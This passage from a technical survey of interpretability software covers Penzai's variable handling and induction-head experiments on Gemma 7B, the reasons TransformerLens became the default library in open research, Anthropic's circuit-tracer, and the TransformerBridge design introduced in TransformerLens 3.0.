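This looks like the list that failed under `jax.jit`, and it would fail in the same way if JAX compiled it directly. Penzai avoids this by freezing variables, which means copying their current values into an immutable pytree. To run a compiled model with variables, the library does the following:

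1. Take the variables out of the model and leave placeholders.
2. Freeze the variables and pass their values to the compiled function as ordinary inputs.
3. Inside the function, create temporary variables from these values, put them in the placeholders, and run the model.
4. Freeze the temporary variables and return their new values along with the model's output.
5. Copy the new values into the original variables.

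The compiled function is pure from the outside. It returns the saved activation as an output, so the user gets numbers instead of a tracer, and gets new ones on every run. `pz.variable_jit` performs all five steps automatically. This works only if Penzai can find every variable the model might change, so a layer must keep its mutable state in its own fields and not in a global list.

Mutable variables also bring back some of the risks of shared state. If a user inserts the same `SaveIntermediate` layer after every softmax using `insert_after`, all the copies share a single variable, and each overwrites the value saved in the previous block. The current version of Penzai's tutorial notebook *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024) uses a different command that creates a new variable for each block.

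V2 became the default in version 0.2.0, and V1 code stopped working unless users updated its import paths. Johnson's paper describes V2.

### Finding induction heads in Gemma 7B

The notebook is the most extensive example of research with Penzai. It documents a search for induction heads in Google's open model Gemma 7B. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The original version, written with Penzai's V1 code, includes a full set of experiments, with a caveat that they are meant to demonstrate the tools and are not a rigorous analysis.

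Gemma 7B has 28 blocks with 16 attention heads each. The notebook needs an accelerator with at least 24 GB of memory, but it can also run on several TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. JAX splits each weight array across the TPUs along the array's last dimension and coordinates the computation, while the user's code handles each array as a whole. A researcher can therefore insert a layer without knowing which chip holds which part of the model. Anthropic's Garçon does something similar through its own server and messages between processes.

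The main test input is the sequence 01976954310149754605, written twice. On the first copy, the model gives the correct next digit a probability of 5 to 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. After about four digits of the second copy, that probability rises to between 80 and 100%.

To find the heads responsible, the notebook inserts a layer after each softmax and saves all 448 attention patterns. The repeated sequence is 20 digits long, so from a digit in the second copy, an induction head should attend 19 tokens back, to the digit that followed the current one in the first copy. The notebook averages each head's attention weight on that token and ranks the heads. Roughly the top six attend sharply to that token. Many of these also attend to digits that follow chance repetitions within the first copy, where copying doesn't help.

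Attention patterns show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model uses the information it retrieves. The notebook tests this by ablating the top ten heads. It makes each head attend entirely to the token that marks the start of the text, where these heads tend to attend when there is nothing to copy, instead of setting their outputs to zero. The model loses most of its ability to repeat the digits. It also gets worse at other digit sequences and somewhat worse at repeated random words. It does about as well as before on a list of countries and capitals and on a passage with repeated sentences, which suggests that it handles those differently.

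Only four of the ten heads are critical: head 13 in block 20, and heads 1, 2 and 5 in block 21. The model stops copying if all four are missing, and restoring any one of them fixes this. Heads in blocks 5 and 14 also have the attention pattern of induction heads, but they can't sustain the copying alone.

This redundancy made a quicker test misleading. The notebook used `jax.grad` to estimate how much slightly weakening each head would affect the predictions. In the intact model the effects were tiny because the other heads compensated. When the notebook computed the gradients with all ten heads ablated, they were large, and the four critical heads had the largest. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

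### Parallel worlds and linear MLPs

The next experiment tests whether the four heads raise the correct digit's logit directly or affect the answer through later heads and MLPs. Wang and colleagues separated routes like these by saving activations in one forward pass and patching them into another. The notebook separates them in a single pass over several copies of the input.

It gives the input an extra axis named `worlds`, with one copy of the text for each experimental condition. Penzai's layers work on the axes they need and repeat over the rest, so the model runs all the copies side by side. New layers inserted at chosen points copy activations from one world to another. For example, the four heads can be ablated in world A and active in world B, with every later layer in B taking its input from A. The heads' output in B can then reach the logits only by the direct route.

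One condition requires a linear approximation of the MLPs. For a function f and two inputs a and b, it is

```
f(b) ≈ f(a) + f'(a)(b − a)
```

With f(x) = x², a = 3 and b = 5, the approximation f(a) + f'(a)(b − a) gives 9 + 6 × 2 = 21, while the true value is 25. For an MLP, a is the input when the four heads are ablated and b is the input when they are active. `jax.jvp` computes f(a) and the change f'(a)(b − a) together, without building the full matrix of derivatives. The notebook wraps each MLP in a new layer that does this calculation. Johnson says hooks can't easily make such replacements. A hook could in principle compute the same approximation, but it would have to run the MLP again.

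The notebook adds the routes one at a time. It measures the correct digit's logit minus the average logit of all ten digits, averaged over the second copy of the sequence:

| Route added for the four heads' output | Change in the measure |
|---|---|
| Directly to the logits | +1.5 |
| Through the values of later attention heads | +1.1 |
| Through the queries and keys of later heads | −0.9 |
| Through the linear approximation of the MLPs | +3.7 |
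| Through the full MLPs | −1.7 |

The MLPs apparently amplify the copied digit, and their nonlinear part then reduces the effect. The exact numbers come from one sequence of digits, and they depend on the order in which the notebook adds the routes, because the routes interact. One of the four heads is in an earlier block than the others, so its output can change theirs. The notebook suggests this may explain part of the drop in the third row.

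Activation patching gives the clearest result. The notebook runs the model on the repeated sequence, but replaces the four heads' values with those from a different sequence that doesn't repeat. The model then assigns high probability to the other sequence's digits. Those digits can enter only through the heads' values, so the values must determine what the model copies.

In the reverse experiment, the notebook runs the sequence that doesn't repeat and patches in the four heads' attention patterns from the repeated one. The model then copies only slightly. Patching in the values as well doesn't make it copy either, so something else seems to determine whether it copies at all. The notebook suggests that later MLPs block or fail to amplify the heads' output, which fits the results in the table, but it doesn't test this by patching the MLPs.

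Running conditions in parallel keeps the code short, but computation grows with the number of worlds. The six conditions in the MLP experiment (the five in the table and the fully ablated model) need about six times the arithmetic of one ordinary forward pass, plus the computation for the linear approximations.

### Treescope shows the model as it runs

Johnson wrote Treescope so that researchers could see a model's structure before using it to make edits. Treescope displays Python objects in a notebook as a tree that the user can fold and unfold, and it draws arrays as coloured grids. For a large array, it shows a small slice and a summary of how all the values are distributed. A button beside each part copies the code that selects it, which the user can paste into `pz.select`.

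Penzai's display of a model also fully describes the forward pass. Every step is a layer in the tree, so an inserted layer appears where it will run. If the user removes the weights before displaying the model, the displayed text is valid code that rebuilds the model's structure, including any edits.

According to Penzai's *Guide*, Treescope is now a separate package that users can turn on with one line of code. Johnson says it can display any JAX pytree, models from Equinox and Flax (another JAX library), and PyTorch modules and tensors. PyTorch users can therefore inspect weights and activations with Treescope without converting their models. But the display of a PyTorch model shows only its modules, not the function calls between them.

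### Models still have to be rebuilt

Johnson says that Penzai removes the need for hooks, which is true in the sense that Penzai has no hook registry and a model's author doesn't have to place hook points in advance. But a layer that saves or replaces the attention pattern does the same job as a hook, and the user still has to find the right place to insert it.

`pz.select` works on any pytree, including models from other JAX libraries, but it can only insert something between parts that exist as separate objects. If a programmer writes attention as one layer, with the softmax computed inside it, `pz.select` can't reach the attention scores any more than a PyTorch hook could. The fine-grained access comes from reimplementing the model with Penzai's small layers.

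Penzai includes a general transformer built from these layers. It also includes converters for several families of weights. Johnson's 2024 paper lists Gemma, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B, and the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained for research. It doesn't list GPT-2, the model used in most of the early circuit research. For any other architecture, someone has to assemble the layers and write a converter. Penzai's tutorial *gemma from scratch* works through this for Gemma.

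Converters can contain mistakes, as any reimplementation can. According to the release notes, version 0.2.4, from December 2024, fixed how Penzai converts the RoPE wavelength of Llama and Mistral models (Penzai, 2024). RoPE encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and the wavelength determines how quickly they rotate from one token to the next. A wrong wavelength leaves the shape of every array unchanged, so an affected model would load and run but compute different attention scores. The same release added a check for settings that the converter might not support.

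### Releases and later influence

Development was quick at first. Google DeepMind's *Releases* page shows version 0.2.0 in July 2024, followed within two weeks by 0.2.1, which added Gemma 2. Three more versions came out before the end of the year.

Version 0.2.5 followed on 8 April 2025 and only fixed a broken test, according to Penzai (2025). A year later, the project's SourceForge download page still listed it as the latest version. Development may have continued in the repository, but people who install the packaged library get model support from 2024, before Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025.

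Penzai has far fewer users than TransformerLens, but part of its design has been useful outside interpretability. Coordax, a JAX library for labelled axes in physics simulations and AI climate models, includes a function called `cmap` that applies ordinary array code to labelled data. Coordax's developers say that Penzai inspired `cmap`.

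## Why TransformerLens became the default in open research

Penzai lets researchers edit a model more freely than TransformerLens does, and rust_circuit can test hypotheses that are awkward to express with hooks. Yet the best-known introductory courses teach TransformerLens, and new interpretability tools often support its models first.

### Stars, forks and downloads

Several services track the use of open-source packages. For TransformerLens, Ecosyste.ms and Snyk's *transformer-lens* page list GitHub stars (users' bookmarks or signs of interest) and forks, and DepScope's *transformer-lens* page gives weekly downloads. The figures for Penzai come from Ecosyste.ms, beam's *google-deepmind/penzai* page, and Penzai's page on the package service Cloudsmith.

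| | TransformerLens | Penzai |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 954 (May 2024), 1,418 (September 2024) | 1,779 (May 2025), about 1,900 (October 2026) |
| Forks | 216 (May 2024), 273 (September 2024) | 62 (May 2025), 69 (October 2026) |
| Contributors | 90 (September 2024) | 10 (October 2026) |
| Weekly downloads | 19,350 (April 2026) | 1,774 (undated) |

Penzai had about as many stars as TransformerLens, although the counts come from different dates. Forks are a better sign of use, because people usually fork a repository to change something, while many people who star one never run the code. TransformerLens had one fork for every five stars, and Penzai had one for every 29.

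TransformerLens also has about eleven times as many downloads as Penzai, though this ratio is rough. Cloudsmith's star count for Penzai is lower than the one from May 2025, so its download figure may be old too. Downloads also overstate the number of users, especially for TransformerLens, because a free notebook on Colab, Google's online notebook service, starts from a clean machine each session, so a student may install the same library dozens of times.

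The clearest sign of outside interest in rust_circuit is REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood ran only once, in the winter of 2022–23.

TransformerLens' gallery of research lists eight works, on subjects from modular arithmetic to the board game Othello. Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of them, which suggests he was one of the library's most productive early users. None of the eight is dated later than 2023, so the gallery shows how the library got started but is a poor guide to how many people use it now.

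### Libraries that build on it

Other people's software is stronger evidence, since developers who depend on a library are counting on it to last. ACDC, AutoCircuit and circuitry all work with TransformerLens models. In mid-2024, SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, was also "built on top of TransformerLens", according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms. TransformerLens briefly had its own class for inserting sparse autoencoders into a model, but the maintainers removed it in version 2.0 and began moving the feature to SAELens.

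Meta's research division published a tool for viewing the activity of attention heads and neurons in a browser. According to SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool by facebookresearch*, the tool supports the models that TransformerLens supports. To add any other model, the user has to write a new class and modify the application. NeuronScope, a newer command-line program, wraps TransformerLens. According to Glama's *NeuronScope MCP Server*, it can load any model that `HookedTransformer` can, which in version 3.6.0 of TransformerLens means 249 checkpoints and aliases.

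These tools reinforce the library's position. A developer whose tool supports TransformerLens reaches people who already know the library, and a newcomer who learns it can use all of these tools. But this can't explain how TransformerLens first became popular, because its earliest users chose it before the tools existed.

### Circuit-tracer

Anthropic has not released Garçon, but in May 2025 it released circuit-tracer, a library built on TransformerLens that finds circuits in open models. Anthropic says that two participants in its Fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed it with two of the company's researchers as mentors. Their choice of TransformerLens is informative because their mentors worked at the company that built Garçon.

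Circuit-tracer studies features instead of whole attention heads. It relies on transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input, turns it into a long list of features of which only a few are active, and predicts the MLP's output from those. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how the library then measures the influence of one feature on another:

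1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Hold the attention patterns and LayerNorm's scaling factors at the values they had in that run. What remains between one feature and the next is linear.
3. Choose a target, such as a later feature or a logit, and run one backward pass from it. This gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on the target.
4. Repeat for the other targets, then drop the weak connections.

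To see why the second step helps, suppose an early feature has an activation of 3. Per unit of activation, it adds a vector to the residual stream whose dot product with a later feature's input direction is 2, and LayerNorm divides by 4. With the 4 held fixed, the direct effect is 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5, and doubling the early feature's activation doubles the effect. The drawback of this step is that the graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular positions. The library also has to include error nodes for whatever the transcoders don't reproduce, and when these carry much of the signal, the graph can miss important mechanisms.

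In one demonstration, the team gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. A similar prompt about Oakland gave them features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The most likely next word changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%.

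An experiment like this needs named access to the input and output of every MLP, and the developers got it from TransformerLens. In the version they described in November 2025, the library's central class is a subclass of `HookedTransformer` by default, so anything a user can do to a TransformerLens model also works on a circuit-tracer model. A second backend, NNsight, wraps the original Hugging Face code and covers every language model on Hugging Face. Hanna and colleagues call it slower and experimental, and it can't move parts of the model out of GPU memory while it computes a graph.

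Anthropic's announcement of *circuit-tracer* doesn't name a backend. Hanna and colleagues thank the NNsight team for help with "porting" the library, which suggests that the first release ran only on TransformerLens. TransformerLens was still the default in May 2026, according to the PyPI page for version 0.5.0, though that package came from a fork, not the official repository. Google's Gemma 3 models work only with the NNsight backend.

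So even a project with mentors from Anthropic needed a public library once it planned to release its code, and it chose TransformerLens. The speed difference is some evidence that TransformerLens was also the better technical choice for this job, but the developers had probably spent longer tuning that backend, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two libraries. Hanna and colleagues credit TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene and Penzai as foundations for circuit-finding tools.

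### Public, early and small enough for a free notebook

Garçon wasn't used in open research because nobody outside Anthropic could install it. But public code alone doesn't explain why TransformerLens became the default, since Redwood also published rust_circuit and Google DeepMind published Penzai.

Nanda released TransformerLens in August 2022, well before Penzai and the papers on NNsight and pyvene appeared in 2024. For well over a year, an independent researcher who wanted ready access to a language model's activations had few alternatives besides raw PyTorch hooks. But rust_circuit was nearly as early. Redwood was teaching it to outsiders within months of Nanda's first release, so an early start wasn't enough to make a library the default either.

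The choice of PyTorch and GPT-2 probably mattered more. At 4 bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small's weights take up about half a gigabyte, and the GPU in a free Colab notebook has 15 GB of memory, according to Hanna and colleagues. That leaves plenty of room for a full cache of activations on a short prompt. In TransformerLens' README, Nanda describes this as an attraction of the field, writing that many important open problems need only a small model and a Colab notebook.

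Penzai's most extensive research example studies Gemma 7B and needs at least 24 GB of memory. Penzai can also load the Pythia models, some of which are tiny. But a student who wanted to reproduce Redwood's indirect object circuit would first have had to write a converter for GPT-2, and to learn JAX if they knew only PyTorch.

### One syllabus for the field and the tool

Nanda wrote much of the introductory reading for mechanistic interpretability at about the same time as the library. When Filan interviewed him, he was producing resources to help build the field. The library's README links to a glossary, a reading list, video walkthroughs of papers, and a list of 200 open problems.

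His starter guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes learning TransformerLens "a core goal". It directs readers to tutorials by Callum McDougall and recommends working in Colab to avoid wasting time on setup. The guide's criterion for success is understanding 80% of the solutions. A bonus exercise is to load GPT-2 small in a notebook with TransformerLens.

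McDougall's tutorials are now part of ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers. They consist of coding exercises with worked solutions and use TransformerLens throughout. In one, students write GPT-2 from scratch. Another introduces the library through induction heads. In a third, students replicate the indirect object circuit, including the activation patching and path patching. They learn path patching by writing TransformerLens hooks, and may find it hard to separate the method from the library.

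StefanHex wrote the "50 lines" tutorial while attending another training programme, SERI MATS, in the winter of 2022. He promises that readers can do practical research on transformers after one weekend, with a free Colab account and no hardware. In the tutorial, the reader gives GPT-2 the text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", and the model continues with "Hart". The reader then runs the model again with the surname Carroll. When the reader takes the residual stream at the surname's position after layer 6 from the second run and patches it into the first, the model predicts "Carroll".

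The reader then repeats the patch at every layer and position to map where the information is. The surname stays at its own position through most of the model and moves to the final token mostly around layer 10. Many layers contribute in GPT-2, which makes the map hard to read, so StefanHex switches to a two-layer model that can just about do the task. In that model, the first name moves in layer 0 and the surname in layer 1, and patching individual heads shows that head 1.6 accounts for most of the effect.

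The switch also shows the value of one interface for many models, because the same code runs on both. (The tutorial explains one of the library's compromises, too. By default, TransformerLens doesn't compute each head's separate addition to the residual stream, because that would slow the model down, so the reader has to switch it on.)

Colab's free hardware can run out of GPU memory, and one reader commented under the tutorial that they had reworked the notebook for this reason. The comment also shows that people were still working through the tutorial and fixing it for others.

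Redwood also taught its own tools, but the teaching for TransformerLens could reach more people. Redwood's REMIX program had a fixed group of participants, while anyone with a browser could start Nanda's or McDougall's tutorials at any time. Many of those students probably later wrote their own research code with TransformerLens, but the download counts and gallery can't show how many did.

### The case that it was simply the best tool

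TransformerLens did not have the widest range of features, so that range does not explain why researchers chose it, though it may have been technically better in other ways. JAX can split a Penzai model across several accelerators. Rust_circuit can rewrite a model so that every route through it has its own input, and TransformerLens has no built-in equivalent.

Neither advantage helped much with the research most newcomers were doing. GPT-2 small uses only a small fraction of one GPU's memory, so splitting it across several has no benefit. Hooks were good enough even for some research on routes through the model. ACDC, for example, patches individual edges, and its published code runs on TransformerLens.

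The technical explanation is more convincing when limited to reading and patching activations in small models, for which TransformerLens is very convenient. One call saves nearly every activation, each head has its own weight matrices, and the library removes temporary hooks automatically. These features also make the library easier to teach, so it's hard to tell how much of its adoption came from good design and how much from good tutorials.

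Steady maintenance may also explain why TransformerLens became the default. The *transformer-lens* page on piwheels, a package index for the Raspberry Pi, lists at least 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025. Penzai had six in roughly the same period, and by October 2026 beam showed no commits to it for about a year. But the maintenance could be a result of TransformerLens's popularity, because a library with many users attracts bug reports and people willing to fix them.

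No controlled evidence separates these causes. TransformerLens had nearly all of the advantages at once, and most of them came from Nanda, who wrote the library, much of the introductory reading, and many of the first papers that used it. The closest comparison is rust_circuit, which was public, early and more expressive. Its most obvious gaps were documentation and an easy way to get started, so those are the most plausible reasons it was less widely adopted. Penzai is a less informative comparison because, although it had good documentation, it came late, used JAX and didn't include GPT-2, and any of these could have held it back.

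### Where the lead runs out

An advantage based on small models shrinks as researchers turn to larger ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because experiments on the largest open models need expensive hardware and engineering that most researchers can't manage. A model with 405 billion parameters needs 810 GB of memory at 2 bytes per parameter, which requires at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. Circuit-tracer is designed for models that fit on a single GPU. Hanna and colleagues got it working on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and say the largest model in earlier open-source research of this kind had 2 billion. The largest supported model listed on PyPI is a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which needs the NNsight backend.

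TransformerLens's interface may outlast its model code. tegridy's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an anonymous set of notes, describes nnterp, a library from late 2025 that gives NNsight a TransformerLens-style interface. Someone who learned TransformerLens on GPT-2 in Colab could use familiar commands on models that `HookedTransformer` has never supported.

TransformerLens also handles unusual architectures less well. The current version supports Mamba, a family of models that process text with a running state instead of attention, only experimentally. The maintainers have written 81 tests for it, but their main verification suite doesn't cover it because the suite relies on parts such as transformer blocks and LayerNorms being in the usual places. They plan to revisit this if mixed architectures become a priority or a user asks for it.

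Some companies use both public and internal interpretability tools. Meta's researchers used TransformerLens for a browser tool that they give away. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint post on circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, along with a new version of circuit-tracer. These groups share tools and results publicly, but Anthropic's job advertisements still mention Garçon, and a laboratory that studies its own unreleased models needs access to code and weights that no public library can load.

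Nanda's research has moved on from the kind of problem he wrote TransformerLens for. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes his team's shift away from ambitious attempts at reverse engineering. The team now prefers questions about the safety of today's models, with tasks on which it can measure progress.

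## TransformerLens 3.0: wrapping the original model instead of rewriting it

Version 3.0 of TransformerLens came out on 17 April 2026. It loads models through a new class, `TransformerBridge`, which leaves Hugging Face's code in place and puts hook points around its parts. The release also deprecated the library's hand-written model, `HookedTransformer`, which still works in 3.x. The maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version. In the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, Jonah Larson (2026) calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions.

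### What a hand-written model costs

To support a new architecture, someone had to add its peculiarities to `HookedTransformer`, write a conversion for its weights, and show that the result computed the same logits as the original. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, the 2024 announcement of the previous major version, Bryce Meyer reported that many people didn't know how to add a model, and that matching Hugging Face's logits was a separate problem. Testing was also hard because the smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion parameters, so Meyer considered testing the code on tiny versions with random weights. He listed a general wrapper around Hugging Face models among several possible solutions, but thought that probably none of them would be the right one.

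Errors kept turning up in models TransformerLens already supported. Version 2.8.1, from October 2024, added a tool for comparing logits and corrected the rotary base for Llama 3.1, according to the library's release notes. Earlier results on those models may therefore be based on slightly wrong attention scores. The rotary base is a RoPE setting, like the one Penzai's converter got wrong. A month later, the maintainers announced in the notes for version 2.9.0 that several models now behaved more like the originals. Version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's RoPE again.

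Some differences remain even when the code is right. Each layer of Mixtral has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router scores them and sends each token to only the best two. In fp16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 2 and 4 are about 0.002 apart, so rounding can change which of two closely matched experts comes second. The token then goes through a different MLP, which turns a tiny error into a large one. In TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the developers report that the absolute error in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. An error of that size changes the odds between two tokens by only about 0.2%, but the standard deviation is a poor measure of the error on the rare tokens for which an expert changed. The developers suggest using a more precise number format or skipping weight processing.

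To build the wrapper, Meyer applied for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he mentors. Full funding of $30,000 would also have paid him to maintain the library through the rest of 2025. Nanda, who no longer worked on TransformerLens, had suggested the application and funded the two months. He disclosed that several of his projects would benefit from the wrapper, though he had no financial interest in it.

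A proof of concept already existed, and Meyer expected a beta release within two months, but the finished version took much longer. During the beta, he estimated that the new version covered 90% of the old library's uses, and he kept it in beta to work on the rest. Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026 and completed the release.

### Forty-eight architectures and 9,000 models

Larson says that 3.0 supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with about two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. Each architecture needs only one adapter, which every Hugging Face checkpoint with that architecture can use. An adapter for GPT-2, for example, covers all four sizes and any fine-tuned copies.

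The 9,000 are models the library should be able to load, whether or not anyone has tested them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the reference for the new class, describes a function that checks a model's status and returns "supported" and "verified" as separate values.

### From a Hugging Face block to a hook point

A user loads GPT-2 small and saves its activations with:

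```
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("Hello world")
```

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes what happens during loading:

1. The library loads the configuration, weights and tokenizer from Hugging Face and builds the model with Hugging Face's own code.
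2. It picks the adapter for the architecture. The adapter lists which Hugging Face part plays which role. GPT-2's blocks, for instance, are in a list called `transformer.h`, and the bridge calls them `blocks`.
3. It wraps each part in a general component for embeddings, attention, MLPs, normalisation or whole blocks. Each component has hook points at its input and output.
4. It registers all the hook points under standard names.

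During a forward pass, Hugging Face's code still loops over the layers. When the loop reaches the first block, the wrapper sends the residual stream through a hook point named `blocks.0.hook_in`, runs the original block, and sends the result through `blocks.0.hook_out`.

In `HookedTransformer`, the residual stream entering the first block was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. The bridge keeps that name as an alias. When a user asks for it, the library looks it up in a table, finds `blocks.0.hook_in`, and returns the same tensor. Other names changed in the same way:

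| Activation in the first block | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream going in | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` |
| Residual stream coming out | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.0.hook_out` |
| Queries | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out` |
| Heads' weighted averages | `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.0.attn.o.hook_in` |
| Attention pattern | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | Unchanged |

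The old names describe a value, while most of the new ones describe where that value enters or leaves a part of the model. For example, the heads' weighted averages are now named as the input of the output matrix, `o`.

The documentation is inconsistent about the aliases. According to TransformerLens' migration guide, existing code can keep using them. But TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* states that they are available only after the user turns on compatibility mode. The page on model structure also gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both the attention layer's output and the residual stream after that output is added. These values differ because the second includes everything that was already in the stream. Anyone porting an experiment that used either old name should compare the tensors first.

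### Why the same weights give different activations

`HookedTransformer` folded and centred the weights by default, whereas the bridge loads them as they are. The two-number example of folding from earlier shows the effect. The stream is (5, 1), and the LayerNorm has a scale of (2, 3) and a bias of (1, 0):

| | Bridge by default | `HookedTransformer` by default |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
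| Length of that vector | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Normalised copy | (3, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Next layer's output | 9 | 9 |

Both versions make the same prediction, but the residual stream vector is almost twice as long in the bridge.

To get the old numbers back, the user calls `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. This applies `HookedTransformer`'s default processing and gives activations their old shapes, with a separate dimension for heads. A user who wants only the old names and shapes can pass `no_processing=True`, which leaves the weights unchanged.

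The developers recommend compatibility mode for measuring each component's contribution to a logit. They say that raw weights give wrong answers, which is true if the researcher leaves out the final LayerNorm's learned scale. Folding was a problem for other tools, such as Tuned Lens, a library for reading predictions out of a model's intermediate layers. Tuned Lens applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial loads `HookedTransformer` with folding turned off. The bridge leaves folding off by default.

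Compatibility mode overwrites the weights, and the only way to undo it is to reload the model. To compare raw and processed activations, a researcher must therefore either save the raw activations first or use two copies of the model. The developers also warn against turning the mode on twice.

### Reproducing an older paper

Attention patterns, probabilities and logit differences are the same under either default, apart from rounding. Most of Redwood's work on indirect objects should therefore carry over to the bridge without weight processing. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference and knocked out heads by replacing their outputs with means instead of zeros, and processing affects neither. But their test of whether heads copy names could give different percentages on raw weights, because it multiplies the residual stream directly by a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and folding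 changes both matrices.

Zeroing a head's output can also have a different effect, and a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on `HookedTransformer` activations needs input processed the same way. In these cases the user should turn on compatibility mode before comparing results with published numbers.

Path patching raises a separate problem. In the old library, the hook points for the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values came before LayerNorm. Hugging Face's GPT-2 normalises the stream before calling the attention module, so a simple wrapper around that module has access only to the normalised stream. A vector patched in there is not rescaled as it would have been in the old library. Compatibility mode moves the hook points back to before LayerNorm.

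The bridge can't provide the same interface for every model. OLMo 2 normalises after attention instead of before it, so the same names refer to a different stage of the computation. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values together, and the bridge doesn't offer separate inputs for them. The old library's developers could more easily keep their promise that code written once would work on every model, because they wrote the code for all the models themselves.

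For an exact replication, the safest choice is still the version of the library that the paper used. This was true before the bridge too, since Meyer found that names had changed within the 1.x series. A project written for 1.0 might have needed changes to run on 1.17. He therefore introduced strict version rules, under which the maintainers remove public features only in a new major version from 2.0 on.

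### The attention code that remains

The bridge's basic attention wrapper applies a hook to the input, calls Hugging Face's code and applies another hook to the output. According to its description in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, it does this to match the original output exactly. But this kind of wrapper can't access GPT-2's attention scores or separate its fused queries, keys and values.

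For GPT-2, the bridge therefore still rewrites attention. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) cuts the fused matrix into three, makes a separate linear layer from each part, and flips the weights. It then computes attention itself. Leaving out the handling of caches and special cases, the steps are:

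```
scores  = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) * scale
scores  = apply_mask(scores)
scores  = hook_attn_scores(scores)
pattern = hook_pattern(softmax(scores))
output  = o(pattern @ v)
```

TransformerLens 3.0 replaces GPT-2's original attention code with its own implementation, but runs the rest of the block as Hugging Face wrote it. This lets researchers change the attention scores before the softmax, which they couldn't do with hooks on the original module. It also means the maintainers have to keep a second implementation of attention correct.

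They have already had to copy the layer-dependent scaling option that Hugging Face's fast kernels once ignored. The same listing, a test report from 9 May 2026, shows that none of the project's tests ran the line for this option, so a mistake there could go unnoticed too.

Models with other position schemes need their own attention wrappers. BLOOM-style models, for example, use ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens based on their distance. Their wrapper "reimplements attention with ALiBi bias" (TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.alibi_joint_qkv_attention module*).

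### Adapters still need numerical checks

An adapter is much shorter than a new model, but its author can still get it wrong. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the usual causes in order of frequency, starting with a wrong RoPE setting and then the wrong number of key and value heads. Another common mistake involves the constant by which Gemma multiplies its embeddings. The same details caused trouble in the hand-written models.

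The developers also use the old method to find bugs, comparing the two models part by part until they find a mismatch. In 32-bit precision, the largest difference between the bridge's logits and Hugging Face's is usually below 0.00005, and they treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious. In bf16, a 16-bit format, they accept differences up to 0.01.

Small differences can still come from a real bug. To check for one, the developers repeat the comparison in 64-bit precision. A 32-bit number has about 7 significant digits and a 64-bit number has about 16, so a rounding error should shrink by a factor of roughly 100 million, while a wrong constant or a missing operation produces the same difference in both formats.

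The project's automatic tests don't settle the matter either. When a contributor added M2M100, Meta's translation model, its logits matched the original's exactly, but its generated text scored only 38.6 out of 100 for quality. According to a commit note in the TransformerLens repository, the score was low because the test hadn't specified a target language, which M2M100 needs. The bridge and the original produced identical text, and the model translated correctly once it had a target language.

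The note credits Claude, Anthropic's model, as a co-author of the adapter. At the release, Larson had announced a tool that would use Claude to draft an adapter from a Hugging Face architecture, and said he might eventually automate the whole job.

### Missing features and changes since April

The first version of the bridge dropped several loading options, including those for splitting a model across GPUs, setting its maximum text length and loading only its first few layers. Larson asked users who needed them to describe what they were doing. By June 2026, the first two were back and users could also pass Hugging Face's own instructions for distributing a model, but the third was still missing.

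`HookedTransformer` could take a residual stream from the middle of the model and run only the remaining layers, which saves time when an experiment changes something late in the model. The bridge can still stop early, but it raises an error if a user tries to start in the middle, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over the layers. The developers considered altering that code while it runs, but rejected this as too likely to break when Hugging Face changes it.

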